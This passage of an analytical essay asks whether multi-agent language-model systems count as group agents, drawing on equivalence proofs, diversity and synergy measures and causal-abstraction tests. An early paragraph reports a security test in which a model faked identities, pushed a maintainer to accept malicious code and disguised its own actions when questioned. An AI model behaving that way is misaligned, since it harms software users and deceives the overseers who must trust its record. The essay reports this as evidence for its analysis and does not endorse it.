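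An assigned goal also doesn't settle which other goals a system will pursue. Fourie discusses instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach its programmed goal. He cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a security test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that was unreleased at the time. The model created fake identities, tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and altered its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence, and it concerns a single model. But the agents on the message board developed a shared aim in much the same way when they couldn't complete their assigned tasks.

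The goal's lapse matters more for some designs than for others. A run of Magentic-One can involve many decisions, each of which should fit the facts the team has already recorded, so the team resembles the bridge company. A standard debate stops after answering one question, so the group never makes a second decision that could conflict with the first. Being short-lived doesn't rule out group agency, but the group has to last long enough to make later judgments that should fit its earlier ones.

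### One agent talking to itself

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) makes the best case that many of these groups have only one member. It observes that in most multi-agent systems all the agents share one model and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions in the workflow. It then proves that, under certain conditions, a single agent can take over all the roles without changing the result.

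The proof is short. At each step, the workflow selects an agent i with instructions pᵢ and gives the model those instructions together with the history h of the run so far. The model then produces a message m with probability

b(m | pᵢ, h).

A single agent can keep the whole conversation and switch to each role's instructions when that role's turn comes. Each message then has the same distribution as in the multi-agent system, so the complete transcripts do too. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, that the order of turns depends only on the visible history and the tools' results, and that both versions use the same random choices, if any.

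The experimental results are mostly consistent with the theorem. The experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on six benchmarks of coding, maths and question answering. When a single agent performed every role, the average score fell from 78.9 to 77.7 for workflows from AFlow, an existing design tool, and rose by 0.4 points for workflows from OneFlow, the paper's own tool.

But the proof gives every agent the same history h. If the agents have private contexts, agent i responds to hᵢ, which contains only what has reached it, while a single agent that sees the whole history responds to a different input. If the single agent were made to forget everything except hᵢ before each turn, it would be one model called with several separate contexts, as in the original system. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogue, supports a similar conclusion. It shows that, with one model,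 a system with separate settings for each role can do anything a system with one shared setting can do, because it can give every role the same setting.

The objection is therefore strongest against agents that read the same text. CAMEL's trader and programmer share one conversation and differ in little but their role descriptions, so it's not surprising that they sometimes swapped roles.

### What makes two members distinct

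A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and two copies of a model have the same weights. People on a committee have different brains, but they may have attended the same school and learned the same methods. Two doctors with identical training are still two members of a medical panel if one has examined the patient's heart and the other the lungs.

Shared weights do make agents less independent. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measure this by counting effective channels, which are independent sources of information about the answer. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way provide one channel between them. Suppose each new channel has a chance α of supplying evidence that was missing. In Yang and colleagues' model, the share of the original uncertainty left after K channels is on average at most

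(1 − α)ᴷ.

If α is one half, one channel leaves at most 50% of the uncertainty and two leave at most 25%. Adding agents helps only if it raises K. In the experiments, two diverse agents matched or outperformed 16 identical ones.

Differences in instructions can help too. When Yang and colleagues varied only the agents' personas, accuracy on school maths problems rose by 0.8 to 4 percentage points under voting. Personas may help less with creative work. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups with interdisciplinary personas produced the least varied ideas when all the agents ran on one model. With mixed models, their ideas were the most varied on average of the three kinds of group compared, but the test covered only five topics and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

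These results are about how much an extra member contributes, but a member that contributes little may still be a member, just as a board whose directors all think alike is still a board, though a poor one. Whether there are several members at all seems to depend mostly on the agents' contexts, which determine what each agent can know and respond to. Memory carries differences in context from one call to the next, and tools let one agent find out or do things that another can't. Different weights add different habits of reasoning, which makes the agents less likely to all make the same mistake.

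### Two copies with different evidence

Suppose A and B are copies of one model, both instructed to hold back an update if the chance that it locks customers out is above 20%. The update will lock customers out only if they use security keys and its login code fails with those keys.

A reads the test log and learns that login with security keys fails. It has no information about these customers, but it knows that about 10% of customer groups use security keys, so it puts the risk of a lockout at 10% and would ship the update. B reads the customer file and learns that every customer uses a security key. It hasn't seen the log, but it knows that only about 5% of updates break this kind of login, so it puts the risk at 5% and would also ship the update, which will lock every customer out.

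If the developer swapped the two contexts, A and B would swap their answers. They differ only in their evidence, but this is enough for each to have information that the other needs. What happens next depends on how the system combines it:

- If A and B vote on whether to ship, the result is two to nil in favour. The evidence stays in separate contexts.
- If they exchange findings, both put the risk at 100% and vote to hold. The group reaches the right decision, but a poll of its members would now give the same answer.
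- If A reports only whether login with security keys works, B reports only whether the customers use them, and the program applies the rule to both findings, the system holds the update. A and B would still vote to ship if someone asked them.

In the last case, the members are copies of one model, yet the system has reached a judgment that neither of them holds, as the company did with its electrocution guard. This doesn't yet make the system a group agent, since it has judged only one question, but its members' identical weights don't rule that out.

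A single agent with both documents in its context would also hold the update, and if the documents are short, that would be the simpler design. But this doesn't show that the two agents are really one, just as two clerks aren't shown to be one person by the fact that one accountant can often do their work.

### Whether the members have to be agents

If Barandiaran and Almendros are right that a language model is closer to "a library-that-talks" than to an agent, a system of such models might contain no agents, and calling it a group agent would seem odd.

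*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) distinguishes multi-agent systems from multi-system agents. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that is not itself an agent. The article's example is a set of AI traders that analyse different market data and share information but have no common goal. A multi-system agent is a single agent made of parts that are not agents, as a human body is made of cells. Even if model calls aren't agents, a well-organised system of them could still be an agent, as a body is.

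Pettit's hive example suggests that an agent's parts may contribute mechanically, without goals or beliefs of their own. We might hesitate to call such a system a *group* agent, since there would be no individual goals or beliefs for the group's to go beyond. But on List's conditions, the members of a multi-agent language-model system are fairly unlikely to lack goals and beliefs. A language-model agent with a memory, a task and some tools has states that function as beliefs and goals, and it acts on them, even if a bare model call does not.

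List's conditions for agency don't require a group's members to be conscious. Someone who accepts that companies are agents might still think that their agency depends on having members with minds. Fourie describes the philosopher Velasquez's related view that intentions literally reside only in the conscious minds of individuals, so we can only speak as if a corporation had them. This view counts against companies as well as software. To exclude only the software, one would have to explain why a company needs conscious members in order to have a goal, keep consistent records and follow a decision procedure.

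### Whether these are multi-agent systems at all

Researchers have studied multi-agent systems, in which programs interact, since the 1980s, and some of them think that language-model developers have adopted the term without the features it describes. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a position paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that many of the new systems lack autonomy, social interaction and structured environments.

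La Malfa and colleagues start from a definition used in earlier research on multi-agent systems. An intelligent agent is reactive, because it responds to changes around it; proactive, because it takes the initiative towards its goals; and social, because it can reason about other agents' goals, negotiate with them and enlist their help. They grant that language-model agents are reactive and proactive but deny that they are natively social. Developers train the models to answer users, then script their cooperation with prompts, an orchestrator or a workflow. Several of the resulting systems, they say, are little more than a majority vote.

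Their other complaints concern the surroundings in which the agents work:

- Most of the roughly 110 benchmark papers they surveyed present the environment to the agents as text. They blame reliance on free text for failures such as CAMEL's role swaps. "A car is coming", for example, can be a piece of information or a warning. Older systems used structured languages that mark what kind of message an agent is sending.
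- Agents usually take turns or run in parallel batches, whereas in a natively asynchronous system each agent acts in its own time. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that modelled or discussed such interaction, in a literature of more than 1,400 articles.
- Of more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, only a few define a way to measure it. The study of Smallville describes how a suggestion to one character led others into complex behaviour, but it gives no formal account of emergence.

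The objection applies most clearly to fixed pipelines, where code determines every exchange. It also applies readily to standard debates, because the program fixes the turns and voting often explains most of the benefit. The software-company systems follow scripts too, although part of the complaint about free text doesn't apply to MetaGPT, which uses structured documents. In most hierarchies, the workers cooperate because an orchestrator tells them to. The objection is weaker against Smallville, where the characters choose whom to talk to and share a world of places and objects.

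Some of the evidence is now out of date. The agents on the message board found one another without any workflow, and OpenAI attributes this to training much like the kind La Malfa and colleagues recommended. Teammates in Claude Code's agent teams can also coordinate without their lead.

The missing features also matter less to group agency than to multi-agent research. Hammond (2016) describes a case, loosely based on the 2008 financial crisis, in which a corporation acts intentionally through two employees who don't know of each other. If he is right, the members of a group agent need not be sociable, or even aware of each other. They also don't need to act at the same time, since a committee whose members speak in turn can reach a decision. Autonomy matters more, because a group whose developer has fixed every step in advance can't meet the goal condition in full.

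### A standard written for people and machines together

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* asks for much less of the members. It proposes three criteria for collectives of humans and AI systems, such as a radiologist who works with software that detects tumours:

- Goal alignment. The parts share a unified set of goals that guides what they do together.
- Functional complementarity. The parts have different abilities, and together they can do what none of them could do alone.
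- Stable interactivity. The parts stay connected and keep adjusting to one another as circumstances change.

None of these criteria requires the AI to be conscious. But the article leaves moral judgment and control over the goals to the human and says that language models lack any intrinsic purpose, so its author might well refuse to apply the criteria to a system made only of software. Even so, the criteria describe functions that a group of language-model agents could perform.

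Complementarity is the hardest condition for copies of one model to meet, because the article stresses differences in ability. Different tools can create these differences, as with Magentic-One's web-browsing and programming agents. A and B have the same abilities, but their evidence is complementary, and neither could have reached the right verdict alone. It seems reasonable to count this as complementarity too.

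To keep the criteria from admitting too much, the article also requires that a part be deeply integrated into the system and indispensable to how it processes information. A search engine helps a scholar, for example, but its servers don't become part of her mind. The requirement is too strict if it applies to particular agents. When Magentic-One lost its programmer, another worker took over some of the work, and it would be strange if this flexibility counted against the programmer's membership, since companies also replace their employees. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to roles rather than to the agents that fill them.

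The two standards give roughly these results for the five designs:

| | Autonomy, social interaction and structured environment | Goal alignment, complementarity and stable interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipelines | Fail, because code sets every exchange | Fail, because the steps don't adjust to one another |
| Simulated towns | Come closest, because characters choose their contacts in a shared world | Fail, because characters have separate goals |
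| Debate | Mostly fail, because the program fixes the turns | Pass in part, because the agents share a question but often have the same evidence and soon stop |
| Software companies | Mostly fail, because scripts fix the roles and the order of work | Pass in part, because different roles build one product but can't revise the plan together |
| Hierarchies | Pass in part, because the plan is flexible but workers mostly follow instructions | Pass on long tasks if the workers have different tools or evidence |

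Most designs do better on the more permissive criteria for human–machine collectives than on La Malfa and colleagues' standard, but simulated towns do worse. La Malfa and colleagues ask whether a system contains several real agents, while the criteria for collectives concern whether the parts work as one. A town's inhabitants can be lively without sharing a purpose, and a body can have a purpose although its cells are not agents. Whether the parts work as one is more relevant to group agency than whether they are agents themselves.

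Even so, the three criteria alone are too easy for hierarchies to meet. An orchestrator and its workers could share a goal, use different tools and keep adjusting to one another while their ledger contained two contradictory facts. The article also says a collective agent's beliefs should be consistent, citing List and Pettit. With that requirement added, a hierarchy that doesn't check its ledger for contradictions only partly qualifies.

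## Two tests of whether a collection of agents acts as one

The verdicts on the five designs depend on where each system stores its goal, what its agents can read, and whose output settles a decision. Two recent studies instead judge a collection by its behaviour. One measures whether agents' actions taken together carry information that no single agent's actions carry. The other checks whether a model of a single rational agent can predict what the group does. Such tests could be useful where nobody designed the organisation, as with the message board of July 2026, or where its code is secret.

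### Information that only the whole carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, builds his test on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In general, the uncertainty of a variable Y is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of each outcome. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

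I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

A staircase light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the light is on (0 bits), but someone who sees both knows for certain (1 bit). This is the exclusive-or function, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls the canonical example of synergy, meaning information that several sources provide only together.

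Two sources can also provide redundant information, which either one would supply, and unique information, which only one of them has. The total is the sum of the redundant part, the two unique parts and the synergy. It follows that

synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + redundancy.

The release policy is a less extreme example. Suppose half of all updates pass their tests and, independently, half are secure. The team releases an update only if it passes its tests and is secure.

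| | Each source alone | Both together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches, one light | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two identical copies of one report that settles the matter | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Test result and security result, release decision | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.5 or 0.19 bits |

The last row has two answers because mutual information alone doesn't determine the redundancy. A common formula sets it to the smaller of the two single-source values, here 0.31, which gives a synergy of 0.5. One could also argue that two independent findings have no redundancy, which gives a synergy of 0.19. Researchers have proposed many other formulas, and none suits every purpose.

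### A guessing game without messages

Riedl applied these measures to a game that psychologists developed for human groups. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or exchange messages, and they don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

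Agents that all reason alike will usually fail. Suppose the ten guesses must add up to 137 and every agent searches by halving the remaining range. They all start at 25, for a total of 250, and eventually try 13 and 14, which give 130 and 140. They are then stuck, because there is no whole number between 13 and 14. To reach 137, they have to guess different numbers, for example with seven agents guessing 14 and three guessing 13. Human groups manage this by developing roles, in which some people change their guesses in response to the feedback and others keep theirs the same.

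Riedl ran 200 groups on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, with each of three prompts:

- Plain. The agent should help its group reach the mystery number, guess the midpoint of the remaining range and take account of the feedback.
- Personas. Each agent also receives a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computing and likes classical music.
- Personas and thinking about others. The agent should also consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and adapt its own guess to complement theirs.

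The last prompt comes close to telling the agents how to solve the problem, so any complementary roles they take on in response aren't entirely spontaneous. All three prompts also tell the agents that they belong to a group. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) notes that earlier work shows agents coordinating when someone sets them up to do so but leaves open whether they would do it unprompted.

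### Scores and controls

For each agent, Riedl takes the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target (13.7 in the example), and records only whether this is in the upper or lower half of the values. He does the same for the group's error, the difference between the total and the target. Call the group's error V and agent k's deviation Xₖ. One score compares the whole with its parts:

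I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

The first score is positive when the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Redundancy lowers the score because if ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times. A second score measures the synergy in each pair of agents, which is the information about their next guesses that is available only by combining their present guesses. Riedl also measures how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error, and how much the third agent adds to the best pair.

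A positive score could arise even if no agent has thought about the others. When the total is too high, all ten agents learn this and guess lower, so the total can predict the next total better than any one guess can. Riedl therefore compares the real data with altered versions. One version swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another version rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts how the agents respond to one another over time. In some analyses he also removes steady trends, or subtracts the behaviour of simulated agents that only halve the range and never coordinate.

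Some analyses use the formula that sets redundancy to the smaller single-source value. Riedl calls this conservative, because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But in the equation for synergy, every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so overestimating redundancy inflates synergy too. Scoring the shuffled data with the same formula may cancel some of this inflation.

### What the groups did

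A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Most of these results are p-values for the hypothesis that the score is above zero:

| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole compared with parts | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Share of groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy, finer scale, trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
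| Pairwise synergy, finer scale, simulated agents subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The evidence for synergy is mixed, despite the very small p-values. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant whole-versus-parts score on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so this result comes from a slight shift in scores across hundreds of groups. The pairwise results depend on the control. Removing trends leaves synergy in every kind of group except those that thought about others, whereas subtracting the simulated agents leaves it only in those groups. Riedl prefers the second control because it removes what agents would produce without any coordination. That seems the better choice, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest support when a study runs so many tests.

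The result in the last row is much clearer. The agents' guesses reliably predicted where the group was heading only in groups told to think about others. However, a third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so these groups stood out most clearly for their alignment, a form of redundancy. This condition also had the most groups whose members differed from one another in lasting ways.

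Even so, groups in the three conditions solved the task about equally often. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl's explanation is that a group needs members who work toward the same goal and also make different contributions.

Four other models gave broadly similar results, with exceptions. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, solved the task in at most 14% of runs and mostly swung between too high and too low. Qwen3 agents reasoned endlessly about how 8 could be too low and 9 too high, without realising that the others' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

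### What synergy leaves open

Synergy is evidence that the parts of a system depend on one another in ways we couldn't see by looking at each part separately, but it is weaker evidence that the system has integrated its beliefs. In the earlier example, one copy read the test log and the other read the customer file. If each reports its finding and a program combines them, synergy is high because the decision depends on both findings together. If the copies first tell each other everything, their information becomes redundant. The group has integrated its beliefs in both cases, and arguably more thoroughly when both copies know everything. The HiddenBench groups that disclosed all their facts might therefore score low on synergy even though they succeeded.

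The score doesn't reveal a goal either. Riedl uses the distance from the target because he knows what the agents are supposed to achieve. A group that tried to stay away from the target might be just as synergistic. Every prompt includes the aim of reaching the number, but synergy can't show whether the group has that aim or only the ten individual agents do. To find out, someone would have to change the aim and observe what happens.

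A system with no agency can also have high synergy, as the staircase light shows. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition or consciousness from synergy. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) even finds synergy among components in the middle layers of individual language models. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that the result depends on the researcher's choice of parts, outcome, time horizon and definition of redundancy. A claim that a system "has synergy" is incomplete unless it specifies these choices.

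*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "synergy" in a different sense. It proposes dividing a multi-agent system's performance by that of the best single agent with the same budget, and counts a ratio above 1 as synergy. By the averages Kim and colleagues reported, centralised teams would score about 0.99. The ratio is useful for deciding whether a team is worth building, but, as with debate, a group doesn't have to outperform a single agent to be an agent itself.

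### Predicting a group as if it were one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, deal with goals directly. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. List rejects this kind of behavioural definition, but their version is demanding because it requires correct predictions about interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system or its surroundings.

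Their models have two layers. One contains events, such as an action, the state it leads to and a reward. The other contains mechanisms, the rules that produce those events. The mechanism behind an action is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. A policy belongs to an agent with a certain utility function if, however the other mechanisms are set, it is among the policies that give the highest expected utility. (This is best-response rationality. The framework allows other kinds.)

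This definition counts everything as an agent. Even a stone is a perfectly rational agent if its utility is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

To test a group, a researcher writes a detailed model with all the members and a simpler one in which a single agent stands for the group. She also needs a translation τ from detailed events to simple ones, and a translation ω from interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

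P(τ(events) in the detailed model after y) = P(events in the simple model after ω(y)).

She gets the same result whether she intervenes on the real group and then summarises what happens, or summarises the intervention and uses the simple model to predict what happens. The abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on the simple model also corresponds to one on the detailed model.

### The actor and the critic

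Their main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An actor aims to choose actions that a critic predicts will bring high rewards, while the critic aims to make those predictions accurate. Neither has the goal of getting a high reward, but the pair seems to have that goal.

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7, and both otherwise lead to state 0. State 1 gives a reward 90% of the time and state 0 does so 10% of the time. A researcher then intervenes by swapping these two reward probabilities.

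| | Expected reward, action 0 | Expected reward, action 1 | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.26 | 0.66 | Action 1 |
| After the swap | 0.74 | 0.34 | Action 0 |

An accurate critic predicts exactly these rewards, so the actor switches from action 1 to action 0, as would a single agent that wanted the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair and the single agent behave the same way for all such probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair. This explains why the pair has a reason to influence the state, which determines the reward, even though neither the actor nor the critic appears to have one when considered separately.

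The match depends on the critic adjusting to the new rewards. If the critic did not update its predictions, the actor would keep choosing action 1, and the one-agent model would be wrong.

Two agents with the same goal can fail this test. Suppose each chooses 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if both agents have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. The one-agent model fails because it rules out this outcome. It succeeds if each agent chooses assuming the other will match its choice. Even on this behavioural account, then, whether agents with a shared goal form a collective agent depends on how they reason about each other.

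### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation in which five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen i gains from her own country's pollution q, up to a point, and loses from the world total Q. Her utility is

aᵢq − bᵢq² − dᵢQ²,

where aᵢ, bᵢ and dᵢ differ from person to person. The interventions lower some citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model has just five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form. A neural network learns from 1,000 examples how changes in the citizens translate into changes in the countries. The researchers then test its predictions on 500 new interventions and compare them with a baseline that expects no reaction at all.

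| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty their best option, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. The citizens' utilities add up to (Σaᵢ)q − (Σbᵢ)q² − (Σdᵢ)Q², which has the same form as one citizen's utility. The country must therefore behave exactly like one large citizen, and the small remaining error comes from the network's estimates.

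The success of median voting, in which the country adopts the middle vote, is more informative because no such formula guarantees it. But the citizens vote on a single number, so they can be ordered along a line, and List showed that majority voting gives consistent results when voters can be ordered this way. The simulation doesn't include connected questions like those in the release table.

Under the random dictator rule, the country draws one citizen by lot and follows her preferences. The one-agent model predicts poorly here because the country's goal changes with each draw. If one citizen were dictator for life, the model should predict very well, since the country would do what one rational person wanted. Good prediction can therefore mean either that a group has formed a single will or that one member controls it.

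### A proof that some groups are not agents

Proposition 16 gives conditions under which a group can't be a non-trivial agent. Suppose that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that one of its decisions stands for the group. Assume also that

1. the translation of that decision's inputs loses no information, so that different inputs in the detailed model never become the same input in the simple one;
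2. the members' mechanisms are independent, meaning that each stays the same however the other mechanisms are set.

Then the group's decision is not that of a non-trivial agent. The idea of the proof is that if no member changes its rule, the relation between the group's inputs and its output can't change either, and a translation that loses nothing preserves that relation. The group therefore never changes its policy, which a non-trivial agent must do in some circumstances.

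The proposition concerns rules, not actions. A thermostat turns the heating on and off as the temperature changes, but it follows one rule throughout.

Jørgensen and colleagues don't apply the proposition to language-model pipelines, so this application is an inference. In a fixed pipeline, the model's weights, the prompts and the code together determine how each call turns its input text into output text. Suppose the updates begin to go to hospitals, and nothing in the pipeline's input mentions this. Each call still follows the same rule. If the simple model also preserves everything the calls read, both assumptions hold, so the pipeline isn't a non-trivial agent. *Discovering Agents* gave a similar reason for denying that a finished thermostat is an agent.

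The same argument excludes a single model with frozen weights. Such a model has one fixed rule for turning its context into output, and it responds to any new information by applying that rule. Even an orchestrator that rewrites its plan when a tool disappears can be described as following a fixed rule that maps "tool missing" to "new plan". So the proposition gives no reason to rank a pipeline below a single language-model agent or a hierarchy. Someone who accepts that a frozen model with tools can be an agent can't use the proposition against the pipeline alone.

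We can avoid this conclusion by changing what counts as the system or as its rule. If the system includes training, its rules are no longer independent, because training adjusts the weights to the rewards. Another option is to treat stored text as part of the policy. When a ledger records that the customers are hospitals, the orchestrator will read every later report differently. It seems natural to call this a new policy, but it is equally correct to call it the old policy with a new input. We could also describe a doctor who reads a new guideline in either way. Under this framework, the researcher chooses which description to use.

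The first assumption also matters. If the simple model includes only the fact that a report arrived, not its contents, a change in what the reports contain will look like a change of policy. The proof also seems to require that the simple model's inputs include everything the members respond to, since omitting an input could have the same effect. A crude description can therefore make a system look more like an agent than a detailed description does.

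### Where prediction and inspection disagree

Riedl and Rosas regard information decomposition and causal abstraction as complementary. Decomposition shows what kind of information the parts carry, while abstraction identifies a simpler model that works. Neither replaces inspecting the system, and the wheat market from the first section shows why.

Suppose four buyers would pay up to 10, 7, 6 and 4 for a sack of wheat, and four sellers have costs of 3, 5, 8 and 9. At a price of 6.5, two sacks change hands. A single trader who wanted to maximise everyone's total gain would also trade two. If a frost raises every seller's cost by 4, the market and the single trader would both trade one. The one-agent model perfectly predicts how the market responds to changes in weather and taste. Jørgensen and colleagues mention markets of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might see as unified.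 Yet the market meets none of the three conditions for group agency.

A wider set of interventions would distinguish the market from the single trader. If the sellers merge into one firm that charges everyone the same price, the firm earns most by selling one sack at 10, although selling two would still give the larger total gain. The single trader would still trade two sacks. The result of the behavioural test therefore depends on which interventions the researcher includes, and a translation that doesn't cover mergers won't show the difference.

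Inspection has the opposite weakness. A ledger may state a goal that the agents ignore, and a vote may look decisive even though some members' votes never change the result. The interventions described in the first section expose such cases, but they start from a part of the design and check whether it works as intended. The causal account starts from the behaviour of the whole system and doesn't require any particular part to exist.

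The two tests give different results for a system with a leader. If an orchestrator can overrule every worker, a one-agent model may predict the system very well, just as it would predict a country with a permanent dictator. Inspection, however, shows that the system only partly meets the decision condition. The good prediction isn't evidence of a group agent here, because the agent being modeled may be the orchestrator.

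### An intervention test for a hierarchy

Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying their framework to language-model systems but don't do so. They suggest checking whether agents in a debate are secretly working together towards a goal other than finding the truth, and whether agents that share a memory or an environment have acquired a common goal. A test of the release team with an orchestrator could look like this.

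In the simple model, a single agent gains 1 from shipping a good update and loses L from shipping one that locks customers out. If the chance of a lockout is x, shipping is worthwhile when (1 − x) − Lx > 0, or x < 1/(1 + L). With L = 4, the limit is 20%, as in the example of the two copies. The developer writes L into the shared ledger. A again finds that login with security keys fails, B reads the customer file, and both report to the orchestrator. Without that file, the best estimate of x is 10%.

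The developer compares two one-agent models to find out whether the agent is the team or only its leader. The first model has all the evidence in the system and follows the ledger, while the second has only the orchestrator's context and instructions.

| Intervention | Whole team as one agent | Orchestrator alone |
|---|---|---|
| The customer file is empty | Ship | Ship |
| The customer file is empty, and L rises to 19 in the ledger, which the orchestrator reads | Hold | Hold |
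| Every customer uses security keys, and B reports this | Hold | Hold |
| Every customer uses security keys, but the program deletes this from B's report | Hold | Ship |
| Every customer uses security keys, and only the orchestrator's own instructions change, to shipping at any cost | Hold | Ship |

Only the last two rows distinguish the models. An ordinary hierarchy will probably ship the update in both cases. If B can stop the release by disputing a finding, the team may hold the update even though its leader would have shipped it.

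The developer should run each case many times and include combinations of changes that she didn't use to fit the models. She should also compare both models with a baseline that predicts no reaction, as in the voting simulation. If the whole-team model predicts best, the team's decisions follow a goal and a body of evidence that the orchestrator doesn't control. She would still have to read the ledger, because these results won't reveal contradictory entries that haven't yet affected a release.
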